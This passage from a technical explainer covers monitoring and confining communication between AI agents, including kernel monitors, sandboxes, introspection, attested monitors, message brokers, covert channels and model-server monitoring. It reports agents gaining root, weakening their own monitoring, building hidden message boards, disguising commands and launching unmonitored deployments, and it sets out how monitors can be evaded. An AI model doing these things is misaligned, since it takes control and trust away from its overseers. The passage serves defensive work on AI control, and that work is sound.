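When an agent searches every file in a directory for a word, the kernel records that the agent read all of them, although the search might return only one line to the agent's model. In a graph of messages between agents, the searching agent would seem to have received every note in the directory. Such searches caused 17 of Tether's 74 false alarms.

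### What a kernel monitor has to trust

All the blocking tools assume that the kernel is intact, as does Agent-Warden. The agent must also lack administrator rights, because an administrator can normally stop the monitor, remove its eBPF programs or change its rules.

If these conditions hold, a kernel monitor is much harder to evade than a framework's log. The AARM specification rates kernel monitoring as the hardest to bypass of the designs it considers. If the conditions don't hold, the operator may not notice, because a disabled monitor and an inactive agent can produce the same empty log. The monitor should therefore send a regular signal to another machine, which raises an alarm if the signal stops.

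The condition on administrator rights is easy to break by accident, because coding agents often run under a developer's own account, which may have those rights. Canale and Soulis accept that a determined local administrator can defeat any detector on the computer. An agent should therefore run under its own account with few permissions, and an account it can't use should load the monitor.

Capable agents also make it less safe to assume that the kernel stays intact. *ClawLess* (2026), a security model for agents, assumes that they can carry out sophisticated attacks on any security mechanism and will eventually turn malicious. This assumption is cautious, but OpenAI's agents did gain administrator rights over the package repository and later over the cluster that ran it. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened parts of their own monitoring during internal coding tasks,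 according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

An operator can reduce the damage from a compromised kernel by giving each agent a virtual machine with its own kernel. The host's kernel then no longer receives the system calls made inside that machine, so the operator has to reconsider where to put the monitor.

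## Sandboxes and virtual machines: where a monitor can stand

How much a monitor in the host kernel can record depends on the agents' sandbox. In some sandboxes, every system call that an agent's commands make goes straight to the host kernel. In others, a second kernel handles most of these calls, and the host kernel receives only what the second kernel passes on.

### What the host sees through each kind of sandbox

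A container is a group of ordinary processes on the host. The host's kernel gives them their own view of files, processes and network connections, and it can limit their resources and block some of their system calls. Otherwise it treats them like any other processes. If agents A and B run in two containers that share a folder, the same kernel handles A's write to "request.txt" and B's read of it, so an eBPF monitor in that kernel can record both events with the filename.

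Sharing a kernel also makes containers weaker. The documentation for gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, describes a program confined this way as "only one system call away from host compromise". Blocking more system calls helps but breaks programs that need them. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) cites a finding that a typical Ubuntu Linux installation needs 224 different system calls.

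gVisor deals with this problem by adding a user-space kernel. This is a program, called the Sentry, that runs on the host like any other but acts as the kernel for everything in the sandbox. The Sentry handles each system call itself and never passes one straight through. When a sandboxed process asks for its own ID number, for example, the Sentry looks it up in its own table, and the process never appears in the host's process list. If A and B share a sandbox, the bytes that A sends B through a pipe also stay inside. The host's kernel may receive only a `futex` call, which makes one thread wait for another.

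Files and network traffic do reach the host, but with less detail. gVisor's *Security Model* explains that a helper process opens files on the host and hands them to the sandbox, which reads and writes them. The host's kernel would therefore attribute both A's write and B's read to gVisor. The Sentry also builds network packets itself, so the host receives them with no record of which process sent them.

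Firecracker, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) developed for its own cloud, runs small virtual machines called microVMs. Each has its own Linux kernel and only a few virtual devices. On the host, a microVM appears as a single process, whatever runs inside it.

A microVM's disk activity reaches the host as reads and writes of blocks of data. Agache and colleagues chose blocks over shared folders because file systems are large and complex, and a guest limited to blocks can reach much less of the host's kernel. This choice also hides filenames from the host. A guest may also keep recently used disk data in its own memory, so if B reads the note soon after A writes it, the host may record one delayed disk write and no read.

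The table shows what a monitor in the host's kernel could record without help from inside the sandbox.

| What an agent does | Container | gVisor | Firecracker microVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts a program | Visible | Stays inside | Stays inside |
| Writes to a file on disk | Visible, with the filename | Visible as a write by gVisor | Visible as disk blocks, perhaps later |
| Sends text through a pipe to an agent in the same sandbox | Visible | Stays inside, except perhaps a `futex` call | Stays inside |
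| Sends a request to another machine | Visible, with the process | Visible as packets | Visible as packets |
| Passes text to another agent in the same process | Stays inside | Stays inside | Stays inside |

Stronger isolation often reduces what a monitor on the host can record, because a barrier that keeps an agent's system calls away from the host's kernel also keeps them away from any monitor there. Many sandboxes for coding agents still share the host's kernel, according to *SideKernel* (2026). Hosted services such as E2B and Vercel Sandbox use Firecracker virtual machines. If an operator switches from containers to virtual machines, as OpenAI did after the 2026 incident, a host monitor that used to work may record very little.

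The operator loses less visibility if each agent has its own virtual machine. Agents in separate machines share no pipes or local files unless the operator provides them. Unless the agents use a hidden channel, their messages pass through the host on the way from one machine to the other. Firecracker makes this setup practical because each microVM adds less than 5 MB of memory overhead and starts running its application in under 125 milliseconds.

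*Tracekit Box* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents. It runs every job in its own microVM, and the host decides which channels the guest gets. The checks are placed on those channels because the design treats the guest as the attacker. The system stores its records in a hash chain, and outside witnesses can sign its checkpoints, but the records cover only what leaves the microVM.

### How operators recover the missing events

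An operator can recover much of the lost detail by collecting events from the second kernel. Falco, an open-source security monitor, originally could not follow system calls inside gVisor. InfoQ (2022) reported that engineers from Google and the security company Sysdig solved this by connecting Falco to the Sentry. According to gVisor's *Runtime Monitoring*, the sandbox can now report every system call to a monitor outside it, and many sandboxes can share one monitor.

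*Threat Detection in gVisor* (Voznika, 2022) gives the example of an attacker who takes over a web server, writes a script and makes it executable. A web server shouldn't do this, so the monitor raises an alert and can kill the container. The same rule would work poorly for coding agents, which write and run scripts all the time. But the monitored events can include full file paths, so an operator could still use them to work out which process wrote "request.txt" and which read it.

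The monitor has to trust the Sentry, which produces these events. An attacker who controls the Sentry might be able to falsify them without breaking out of gVisor. Breaking out also requires exploiting the host's kernel, which shares no code with the Sentry.

For virtual machines, the operator can put the monitor in the guest's kernel. Kata Containers' *Ant Group's Cloud Workload Protection Platform (Ant CWPP)* describes a system that the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group uses in production. Kata runs containers inside lightweight virtual machines, so the host cannot record new processes, file changes or system calls within them. Ant therefore runs a security program on the host that loads eBPF programs into each guest's kernel, where they record events and can also block them.

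Running the monitor in the guest's kernel limits the damage from mistakes. A faulty monitor in the host's kernel can crash every container on the machine, while a fault in one guest's kernel should affect only that guest. However, the monitor then shares a kernel with the commands it watches, so an agent that gains administrator rights inside the guest may be able to disable it. The agent would still have to escape from the guest to attack the host.

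### Four places that count as "inside the host"

A monitor "inside the host" can run in the agent's own process, the guest's kernel, the host's kernel or the hypervisor. These places differ in what a monitor can observe and in how easily an agent can interfere with it.

| Where the monitor runs | Visibility | Resistance to a compromised agent | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's process | Text and function calls in that process, but little of what other programs do | Low; an agent that can alter the process can alter the monitor | Little extra computing, but each framework needs its own code |
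| Guest's kernel | System calls in that guest, with processes and filenames | Medium; it depends on the agent not gaining administrator rights in the guest | One monitor to load and maintain in every guest |
| Host's kernel | System calls from containers; mostly disk and network activity from virtual machines | Medium for containers, high for virtual machines | One monitor for the whole host |
| Hypervisor | The guest's memory, processor state, disk and network traffic, all in raw form | High; the agent has to escape from the guest, but it may be able to mislead the monitor | Low for occasional checks, high for frequent events; needs detailed knowledge of each guest's kernel |

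These labels depend on which layer one starts from, because a container's host is often itself a virtual machine. On July 9, 2026, one of OpenAI's agents gained root access, meaning full administrative control, in the virtual machine around its sandbox, and a second agent did the same that night. That machine's kernel was the host kernel for the agents' containers, but both agents could have reached a monitor there. OpenAI's network controls still blocked the second agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, though the agent later reached it through Artifactory.

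The host's kernel and the hypervisor are not fully separate either. Firecracker relies on KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines, so an agent that took over the host's kernel could defeat monitors in both places. Agache and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping Firecracker small. It has about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million in QEMU, an older program for the same job. Firecracker also runs inside its own sandbox, so an agent that broke into the Firecracker process would be limited to 24 different system calls, apart from device-control requests.

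Moving existing work into stronger sandboxes can be a much bigger burden than the extra memory they need. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays" from meeting the company's new security standards, which include network isolation and continuous testing as well as stronger sandboxes.

### Reading a guest's memory from outside

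*A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (Garfinkel and Rosenblum, 2003) proposed a way to avoid choosing between a well-placed monitor and a well-protected one. The monitor runs outside the guest and reads the guest's memory through the hypervisor. Garfinkel and Rosenblum called this virtual machine introspection.

The method uses three properties of a hypervisor. Software in the guest cannot change the monitor, the hypervisor can read everything in the guest's memory, and it can intervene when certain events occur. For example, it can stop the guest when a program tries to modify a protected part of the kernel.

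To find agent A's note, the monitor would start with the raw contents of memory, where nothing marks the beginning of a process or a file. It therefore needs a map of the guest's exact kernel version, which shows where the kernel's list of processes is and how each entry is laid out. The monitor follows this list to B's shell, then to the shell's open files, and finally to the memory where the kernel keeps the contents of "request.txt". If the note is still there, the monitor can read it.

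Garfinkel and Rosenblum built a prototype called Livewire, which got its map from the kernel's debugging information. One of its checks compared the process list in memory with the list that the guest's own tools reported, since a difference could mean an attacker was hiding something. Another check searched memory for text from known attack programs. It often found these programs before anyone had run them, because the kernel had copied their files into memory. A third check write-protected sensitive parts of the kernel and blocked every kernel backdoor in the tests.

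The advantage of introspection over the kernel tools for monitoring agents is that the hypervisor could in principle read text that two agents in one process exchange through a function call, because that text is in the guest's memory. The monitor would need to know how both the kernel and the agent framework arrange their data in memory, and it would have to read the text before the framework overwrote it.

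A monitor that checks memory every few seconds could also easily miss a message that passes through a pipe between checks. The hypervisor could notify the monitor of every system call instead, but Garfinkel and Rosenblum expected this to slow the guest considerably. Their event checks had no measurable overhead in normal use because only clear misuse triggered them.

The monitor can also misinterpret what it reads. A search term that worked well on files caused false alarms when Livewire applied it to all of memory. The guest's kernel may also change a list while the monitor is reading it. An agent that controls the kernel may be able to change the structures the map depends on, and malformed data could crash the monitor. Livewire protected some of these structures, but its developers acknowledged that many others remained exposed. If the monitor does crash, the hypervisor can pause the guest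 until the monitor restarts, so the guest doesn't have to run unobserved.

According to *RealmEye* (2026), much of the later research concentrated on interpreting memory. Researchers also used introspection for firewalls and malware analysis. The technique is still being actively researched, but it does not seem to have become a standard way to monitor AI agents. Ant Group, for example, monitors its virtual machines with eBPF programs in the guest's kernel, and *Tracekit Box* places its checks at the exits.

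### Encrypted guests and attested monitors

Introspection works only if the host can read its guests' memory. Confidential computing removes that ability, so a company can run a virtual machine on a cloud provider's hardware without letting the provider read its data. In AMD's version, a separate security processor on the chip manages a different encryption key for each virtual machine. According to *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023), the first generation only kept memory confidential. The second also protected the contents of processor registers, and the third, called SEV-SNP, added protection against a host that corrupts or replays memory.

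With SEV-SNP, the hypervisor cannot read the guest's memory or registers, so a tool like Livewire could not follow the guest's process list or find a note there. The guest still exchanges data with the hypervisor through unencrypted memory, sends packets and uses a disk. The host can measure this activity, but the guest can encrypt the contents first.

An operator who owns the host can avoid the problem by leaving the encryption off. The choice is harder for an operator who rents machines from a cloud provider or worries that an agent could take over the host and read or alter its other guests.

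One answer is to put the monitor inside the encrypted guest but out of the guest kernel's reach. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that the processor can divide a guest into four privilege levels, numbered from 0, the most powerful, to 3. The processor stores which levels may read, write or execute each page of memory. A monitor at level 0 can keep its pages private while the guest's kernel and the agents run at a less privileged level, so even an agent that takes over the kernel cannot alter the monitor. The research system 00SEVen uses this design to restore introspection from within the guest.

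The operator still needs to know that the right monitor is running, because the cloud provider starts the virtual machine. This check is called attestation, and it works as follows:

1. The operator prepares a starting image that contains the monitor and calculates the measurement, or fingerprint, it should produce.
2. When the virtual machine starts, the security processor measures what was actually loaded.
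3. The security processor puts the measurement in a report and signs it with a key that AMD has certified.
4. The operator verifies the signature and compares the two measurements. If they match, the operator can send the guest its credentials and give the agents their tasks.

The launch measurement does not cover what happens after launch. *PS-UIE* (2026) addresses this with a virtual Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a software version of a security chip that stores and signs measurements. The virtual TPM runs at level 0, inside a small service module that *The Road to Trust* (2024) also describes. The operator can request signed evidence while the guest is running, and a compromised guest kernel should not be able to forge it.

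An attested monitor replaces trust in the host with trust in the processor's maker. *SoK* (2025), a review of confidential virtual machines in public clouds, lists the hardware, the security processor's firmware and the processor's microcode among the parts a user has to trust. The certificates lead back to a master key that AMD keeps private and signs itself. These parts can have flaws, and *WeSee* (2024) described how a malicious hypervisor could break SEV-SNP's protection.

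Attestation also proves only which monitor started, and that monitor may have bugs or misread the guest's memory. The host can still shut down the virtual machine or discard the monitor's reports before they reach the operator, so the operator needs an alarm for missing reports here too.

The design does not transfer directly to other processors. Arm's confidential computing system has no equivalent of AMD's privilege levels inside a guest, and *RealmEye* attempts to bring introspection to Arm's system. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), also on Arm, uses a second confidential virtual machine instead of the host to handle the agent machine's network and disk traffic. The paper reports that its network and file rules remain effective even if an agent fully controls its own machine.

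Airlock protects the monitor well because the agent has no access to the machine the monitor runs on. But it requires changes to Arm's firmware layer and the kernels of both virtual machines, so an operator cannot simply add it to an existing system. Airlock also handles only traffic that leaves the agent's machine, so if A and B share that machine, they can still exchange the note through a pipe without Airlock receiving it.

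## Removing unrecorded paths between agents

An operator can change the system so that there is less to monitor, instead of choosing between a monitor inside the host and one outside it. If each agent runs in its own sandbox and only one path connects it to other agents, a single monitor on that path can record every message.

### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described how to force every access through one checkpoint. The US Air Force had commissioned the study because it wanted people with different security clearances to share computers. The defences of the time were designed to keep outsiders out and did little against a legitimate user who could write programs and take over the operating system from within. An agent that can run commands inside a company's network is in much the same position as that user.

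Anderson's proposal was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of permitted uses. The list can take the form of a table, with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might use, and the permitted operations in each cell. The mechanism that does the checking has to meet three requirements:

- It is always invoked. No access can take effect without the check, a property that engineers now call complete mediation.
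- It is tamper-resistant. The programs it checks cannot change it.
- It is small enough to verify. People can analyse and test all of it, so they have grounds for believing that it works.

Anderson described a system that failed all three. On one Honeywell computer, the hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but suspended that check during most of the operating system's work on the user's behalf. Treating the whole operating system as the checking mechanism did not help, because it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely. Testers had also broken into it several times.

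### A message broker as a reference monitor

For messages between agents, the checking mechanism can be a message broker. It works like the recorded message bus described earlier, but also decides whether to allow each message. Its table of permissions has a row for each sender and a column for each recipient. When agent A sends agent B "the test file is missing, send it", the broker looks up whether A may write to B. It also checks the message's length and how many messages A has sent recently. If the broker cannot save a copy of the message on another machine, it should refuse the message, so that a full disk doesn't create an unrecorded channel.

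The table controls only direct messages. Information from agent A can still reach agent C through agent B, so an operator who needs to prevent this has to put A and C in groups with no agent in common.

A broker cannot provide complete mediation by itself, because it checks only the messages that agents send through it. The sandboxes and network rules have to block every other path, which makes them part of the mechanism. Anderson argued similarly that any program exempt from the check is part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standards. A backup tool that can copy files between agents' sandboxes would be such a program.

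To protect the broker from tampering, the operator can run it on a machine where no agent can run commands. Agents should be able to reach only its send and receive functions, and administrators should log in over a separate network.

A broker can meet the size requirement more easily than a general shared service can. Anderson judged that the technology of 1972 could support a dedicated message-switching system for users with different clearances, as long as cleared staff developed it, but not yet a shared computer on which users wrote their own programs. A broker that only checks, records and delivers text can be a short program, although commercial brokers often come with plug-ins and web consoles that the operator would have to remove or verify. The layers that block the other paths, such as Firecracker and the Linux kernel, are much larger. An operator may therefore be able to verify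 the broker, but will have weaker evidence that agents cannot communicate without going through it.

### Closing the other paths

Most of the work is removing the ways agents can communicate without going through the broker. The operator can start by removing any storage that one agent can write to and another can read, including files, shared folders, mailboxes on disk and shared memory. Security Affairs' *Why AI Agent Sandboxes Are Failing Security Tests* recommends separate state for agents that are meant to work independently, because shared storage can become "coordination infrastructure".

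Each agent should probably still have private storage. OpenAI found that agents in training sometimes wrote notes to themselves in shared infrastructure. Other agents came across the notes and inferred that they were not alone. Private storage gives each agent a memory without creating a channel between agents, provided the operator erases the storage before another agent uses it.

The main drawback of removing shared storage is that it makes agents less useful. Two agents on one software project can no longer edit the same folder, so each needs its own copy and something has to merge their changes. The copies also take up disk space, though less if the sandboxes share a read-only base and each stores only its own changes.

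Next, the operator gives each agent its own credential, which prevents impersonation at the broker as it does at a shared service. Anderson's design assumes that the system can always identify every user, and the broker's table is meaningless without that identification. The operator needs software that issues and cancels credentials automatically, perhaps for tens of thousands of runs, and if that software fails, no new agent can start.

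Agents that write software need packages, so an operator can rarely remove the package repository. A read-only mirror prevents agents from leaving files in it. Withdrawing upload permission isn't enough if the mirror fetches and stores packages on request, because a download request can then change what other agents find there. OpenAI's agents built their second message board using only the permissions needed to install a package. The operator should therefore fill the mirror in advance and make sure no agent's request changes what other agents can see.

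A mirror of this kind slows agents down and makes them less useful, because an agent that needs a package nobody anticipated must wait for someone to add it. It can also create a risk. Two of the agents whose actions led up to OpenAI's first message board, in May 2026, were working on tasks that depended on files they could not reach. Operators who cut agents off from resources should check that the agents can still complete their tasks, or at least report that they cannot.

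Other supporting services, such as databases, caches and test servers, need a separate instance for each agent or for each group of agents that are allowed to communicate. Two agents cannot leave notes for each other in a database if each has its own. The main drawback is expense. With 1,000 agents in groups of ten, the operator needs 100 instances of each service instead of one, and staff must keep them all up to date. Caches also save less work, because each one has to fetch the same data. The operator may prefer to do without a service where possible, as OpenAI did with some potentially vulnerable ones.

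Finally, the operator blocks direct connections between sandboxes, so agents can communicate only through the broker. Every message then makes an extra trip over the network and waits to be written to disk. Agents already wait much longer for their models, so the delay should rarely matter. The larger drawbacks are the work of adapting each agent framework to the broker and, as with a message bus, the risk that one failure stops all communication.

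### Why a permitted service extends an agent's reach

Operators usually control a sandbox's network access with an allowlist of permitted destinations. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) explains why such a list can understate what an agent can reach. A package mirror, for example, has its own network connections. If the mirror can reach the internet, an agent that takes control of it can too. OpenAI reached the same conclusion from its incident, in which a ban on direct internet access was not enough because shared services offered indirect paths.

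To estimate an agent's true reach, an operator can start from the allowlist, add everything that each listed service can contact, and repeat until nothing new appears. Suppose agent A may contact only a package mirror, but the mirror can contact the whole internet and supplies packages to 500 other sandboxes. If A took over the mirror, it could send requests anywhere on the internet and change the packages those sandboxes download. If the mirror could contact only two package registries and served only A's group, the same attack would reach only those registries and that group.

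GitLab recommends limiting a mirror's outbound connections to the registries it serves, blocking administrative functions that an ordinary client never needs, and treating any internal service that an untrusted program can reach as if it faced the internet. After the outage of early July, OpenAI similarly restricted the types of request that agents could make to its repository, but by July 8 agents had a new message board there. Measures against a takeover do not stop agents from communicating through a service's ordinary functions, so a service that several isolated agents can reach needs protection against both.

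### What limits on messages can prevent

Once the broker is the only channel, the operator can limit the size and rate of messages. If the broker accepts one message a minute from each agent, and each message is at most 500 bytes, an agent can send at most 720,000 bytes a day. At that rate, a one-megabyte file would take about 33 hours to send, and a 100-gigabyte file, which might hold a large model, would take about 380 years.

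These limits make bulk transfers slow enough for someone to notice and stop them. But 1,000 agents splitting the 100-gigabyte file would finish sending it in about 139 days, so the operator also needs to limit the total that each group of agents can send.

Limits do very little to stop short messages. One message can easily hold a password, an internal address, an instruction to start or a 256-bit cryptographic key, which takes up 32 bytes. In the first three hours of OpenAI's main board, each participating agent posted a message about every eight minutes on average, so a limit of one message a minute per agent would hardly have affected the conversation. It would have slowed the exchange of files, because one agent would have needed almost 17 hours to post a file split into 1,000 pieces.

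Tighter limits also affect legitimate work. An agent that cannot fit a full error report in 500 bytes has to summarise it and may leave out the important line. The operator can set different limits for different pairs of agents, with generous ones for agents working on the same project and strict ones for agents that only need to report that they have finished.

### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how far a program can be kept from passing on information. A customer who runs someone else's program on private data wants to be sure that it cannot send the data to the program's owner. Similarly, an operator of agents wants to be sure that agent A can pass information to agent B only through the broker.

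Under the simplest rule, total isolation, a confined program may not call any other program. Lampson called this "quite impractical" because even ordinary input and output depend on the operating system. A more practical rule lets the program call another that is either trusted or also confined. This is why separate service instances are useful. A database that serves both A and B has to be trusted not to carry information between them, but one that serves only A is confined along with it.

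Lampson divided possible leaks into three kinds, two of which are storage channels and legitimate channels. Storage channels use anything that one program can write and another can read, and the operator closes them by separating the programs' storage and services. Legitimate channels are outputs that the program has to produce. Lampson's example is the bill for using the program, which could contain hidden information but has to reach the program's owner. A strict format can limit that information to a few bits or tens of bits.

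A broker can impose strict formats too. If a message can only name one of 16 files and one of four requests, it has 64 possible forms and carries at most six bits through its content. Sending a 256-bit key would take at least 43 such messages, or 43 minutes at one a minute, and all of them would be in the log. But the agents would be unable to explain a problem that the format's designer had not foreseen.

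The remaining leaks use covert channels, such as a program's effect on system load. Two virtual machines on one host still share processors, memory and disks, so one machine's activity can affect how quickly the other runs. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes such a channel as typically a side effect of trusted software working properly, so there may be no bug to fix. Lampson also doubted that anyone could list every channel in even a moderately complex system.

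Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (2026) describes tests, reported in October 2026, in which agents in separate virtual machines on one host exchanged synthetic secrets at OpenAI's request without a network link or shared file. Most of the channels they used were slow, and the researchers usually pointed the agents to a channel or gave them a protocol. The agents also had the infrastructure's source code and documents about its possible weaknesses. The tests therefore show that capable agents can use such channels with help, but not how often agents would find and use one during ordinary work. The agents in the July incident had a far easier path in the package repository.

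OpenAI now aims for a boundary that holds "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it", as quoted in IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes ongoing tests in which teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet, escape their boundaries or contact agents they are meant to be isolated from. Such tests can reveal a channel but cannot prove that none is left. Anderson argued that when the "tiger teams" of the early 1970s failed to break into a computer, the only safe conclusion was that its security was unknown.

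### How much a slow channel can carry

If an operator cannot close a covert channel, the next best thing is to know how much it could carry. Information theory gives an upper limit. For a channel that sends one of two symbols at a time, such as 0 or 1, the capacity is

C = r(1 - H(p))

where C is the capacity in bits a second, r is the number of symbols sent each second, and p is the probability that noise turns a symbol into the other one. The formula assumes that errors are independent and affect both symbols equally. H(p) measures the uncertainty that the errors create:

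H(p) = -p log2(p) - (1 - p) log2(1 - p)

Suppose a channel carries ten symbols a second and 10% arrive wrong. H(0.1) is about 0.469, so each symbol conveys 0.531 bits and the capacity is about 5.3 bits a second. A 256-bit key would take 48 seconds to send, and the 33-character request for the missing test file would take about 50 seconds. A megabyte would take about 17 days.

Noise reduces the capacity, as the table shows for the same ten symbols a second.

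| Symbols that arrive wrong | Capacity, bits a second | Time for a 256-bit key | Time for a megabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 48 seconds | 17 days |
| 25% | 1.9 | 2 minutes 16 seconds | 49 days |
| 45% | 0.07 | 59 minutes | 3.5 years |
| 49% | 0.003 | 25 hours | 88 years |
| 50% | 0 | Never | Never |

At an error rate of 50%, the channel carries no information because its output is no better than coin tosses, but at 49% a patient sender could still pass on a key in about a day. Lampson had already noted that a suitable encoding can get information through reliably if a program has any effect on the system, however small.

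The times in the table are theoretical minimums. Real agents would probably need longer, because both sides have to find the channel, agree on a code and keep running long enough to use it. But an operator who wants to rule out a leak should still plan for the minimum times, because a better code could bring agents closer to them.

Like a broker with a strict rate limit, a slow covert channel can carry keys, passwords and short instructions but is impractical for large files. The broker records what it carries, but a covert channel usually leaves no sign that anyone has used it.

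The operator can partly defend against these channels by making credentials expire. If credentials expire after an hour, a channel that needs 25 hours to carry one is of little use for stealing them. Hourly expiry would not help against a channel that carries 5.3 bits a second, because the key would still be valid for 59 minutes after it arrived. Expiry also doesn't stop agents from passing on instructions or answers to test questions, which may stay useful for as long as the agents run.

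### Separate hardware, fixed shares and added noise

Separate physical machines are the most reliable remedy, because agents that share no processor, memory or disk cannot affect one another through them. The machines may still share a network switch, a storage system or the model server, so the operator has to check those too. Separate machines also cost more, because if one host can run 100 small virtual machines, 1,200 agents need 12 hosts when they share and 1,200 when they do not. Anderson counted separate computers for separate uses among the extra costs of the Air Force's existing approach, and estimated that the study's whole programme might cut the cost of running computers with classified data by 20% to 40%.

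Operators can reduce this cost by choosing which agents share a host. Agents that are already allowed to write to each other through the broker could share one, because a covert channel between them would add less risk, although it would still let them avoid the log. Agents that must not communicate, such as those taking the same test, would run on different hosts.

A second remedy is to divide the host into fixed shares, so that each virtual machine gets the same processor time, memory and disk capacity whatever the others do. Lampson proposed a similar principle, in which the caller decides in advance how a confined program will affect the system and the operating system enforces that decision. If the division is complete, one agent's activity no longer changes what another can measure, but some parts of a computer are difficult to divide.

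Fixed shares also waste capacity, because one agent cannot use what another leaves idle. This matters especially for AI agents, whose reserved processor time would mostly sit unused during their long waits for the model.

Noise is cheaper to introduce because agents can keep sharing the existing hosts. The system might vary its response times at random or create extra activity, though both slow down legitimate work. As the table shows, raising the error rate from 10% to 25% cuts the capacity by almost two-thirds, but an agent can still send the key in less than two and a half minutes. Capacity also falls in direct proportion to the number of symbols sent per second, so a tenfold cut would increase the sending time from 48 seconds to about eight minutes.

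For most operators, fixed shares or noise may be enough when the main worry is the theft of large files. Separate hardware is much better at stopping agents from passing short secrets and instructions, and its cost is easiest to justify for a small number of high-risk runs. All of these remedies are a lower priority than stopping agents from leaving plain text in a shared service, which is faster and easier than using any channel in OpenAI's October tests.

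### The argument that useful agents need to share

The main objection to this approach is that isolation removes what makes agents useful. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) points out that even a virtual machine has to share resources with its host, because people need to move files in and out and observe the agent. OpenAI trains its frontier models to communicate through a collaboration tool so they can divide up a task and finish it sooner. The company argues that communication between agents is not a problem in itself.

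Isolation also has substantial drawbacks. After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it strengthened and tested its environments and expanded monitoring. On August 18, a significant number of projects were still waiting to move to more secure environments. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the offline environments that the company set up in October for training and testing. These environments lack live internet access, which helps teach models to browse.

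Agents can share work without unrecorded paths. A broker can carry and log every request, result and file that members of a team exchange. This works least well for agents that edit the same files many times an hour, since sending each change through a broker would slow them down. An operator could give such a team one shared workspace, record every read and write there, and isolate the team from all other agents. Monitoring inside the workspace would depend on the methods already described for files and shared services, but messages could not spread outside the team.

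The objection is weak for agents that work on separate tasks. In a test of individual ability, for example, shared answers spoil the result, so the operator loses little by removing every path, including the broker.

Leaving unrecorded paths open is unsafe even when agents have an approved channel. OpenAI found that some models had occasionally improvised channels during training even when the collaboration tool was switched off. The company believes this behaviour generalised from training with the tool, where working with other agents had helped. Closing paths also has limits. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI reached a similar view and now monitors its frontier models in most settings, including all internal uses that involve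 tools, instead of relying on sandboxes alone.

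## Monitoring at the model server

The monitoring that OpenAI now relies on starts at the model server. An agent can act on a message only if the message enters its model's input, and it can compose a message only in its model's output. The model server handles both, so it should have a copy of every message, however the message travels between agents.

When agent A asks for the missing test file, its model's output contains "the test file is missing, send it". Whether agent B finds that note in a file, a pipe or a package repository, the same words appear in B's input the next time B's framework queries the model. Even when two agents in one process communicate through a function call, which no kernel monitor records, the message appears in the sender's model output and the receiver's model input.

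A monitor at the model server could also, in principle, stop B after the note has arrived but before B acts on it, because B cannot respond until the server returns an output. The monitor is fairly safe from the agents too, because a hosted model usually runs on machines where they cannot execute commands.

However, the server has no record of how the note travelled, and B's input may not identify A as the author, so someone has to match the two copies.

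### Messages that escape the model server

An agent's programs can exchange data that no model reads. METR found that OpenAI's agents had set up programs that sent information about the scoring system to the message board after the agent itself had stopped running. The model server would have received the commands that set up these programs, but not the data they later sent, unless another agent's model read it. If another program uses the data directly, a model may never read it. For example, A's script could save a table of results that B's script loads and sorts, without either model reading the numbers.

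The commands in a model's output may also differ from what runs on the machine. In some of the transcripts that METR studied, agents made it look as if they were running one command while they ran another. This method could not hide text that the agents received, and the steps they took to set it up were visible. The transcripts were therefore a more reliable record of what the agents read than of what they did. A kernel monitor on the host could help to check what they did.

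The argument also assumes that the operator controls every model the agents use. An agent with enough computing power could run a downloadable model on its own host, or it could send its requests to another company's model. The operator's server would have no record of either. *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that OpenAI found several cases of a related problem, in which a monitored agent launched a new deployment with monitoring turned off. An operator can reduce these risks by blocking access to other model providers and by refusing to start any workload that has no monitor attached.

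Encoded messages reach the server, but a monitor may not understand them. In an example that OpenAI modelled on what its agents did in training, a web address contains the answer to one test question and a request for the answer to another. Anyone who looked closely at the address could read the message. A compressed file is harder to read, although the server may also have the command that compressed it. The hardest case is ordinary text with a meaning the agents have agreed on, such as a status report that tells another agent to begin. The monitor has to find the agreement, which the agents may have made in text the server recorded earlier.

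Agents could also communicate without text. A model turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and the server keeps some of these in a cache so it doesn't have to recompute them for every new word. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trained network that converts one model's cache into a form that a second model can use, so the second model gains information from the first. Researchers call this latent communication, and the argument fails for it because the message appears in neither model's text.

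For most operators, agents could communicate through the cache only if the operator chose to build the channel, because an agent that receives only text from a hosted model cannot access the cache. The operator could then log each transfer but would not have a readable copy of its contents. Agents that run their own downloadable models on a shared host would not need the operator's help, which is another reason to keep such models out of their sandboxes.

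### How OpenAI's monitor works

OpenAI's older monitoring did not cover every run in which a model used tools. In August 2026, OpenAI described a new system with several stages, each more expensive than the last.

The cheapest stage runs at every token the model produces. Classifiers inspect the model's activations and look for patterns associated with behaviour that OpenAI wants to catch. OpenAI has not published their design, but the simplest classifier of this kind calculates a weighted sum:

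s = w1 a1 + w2 a2 + ... + wn an + b

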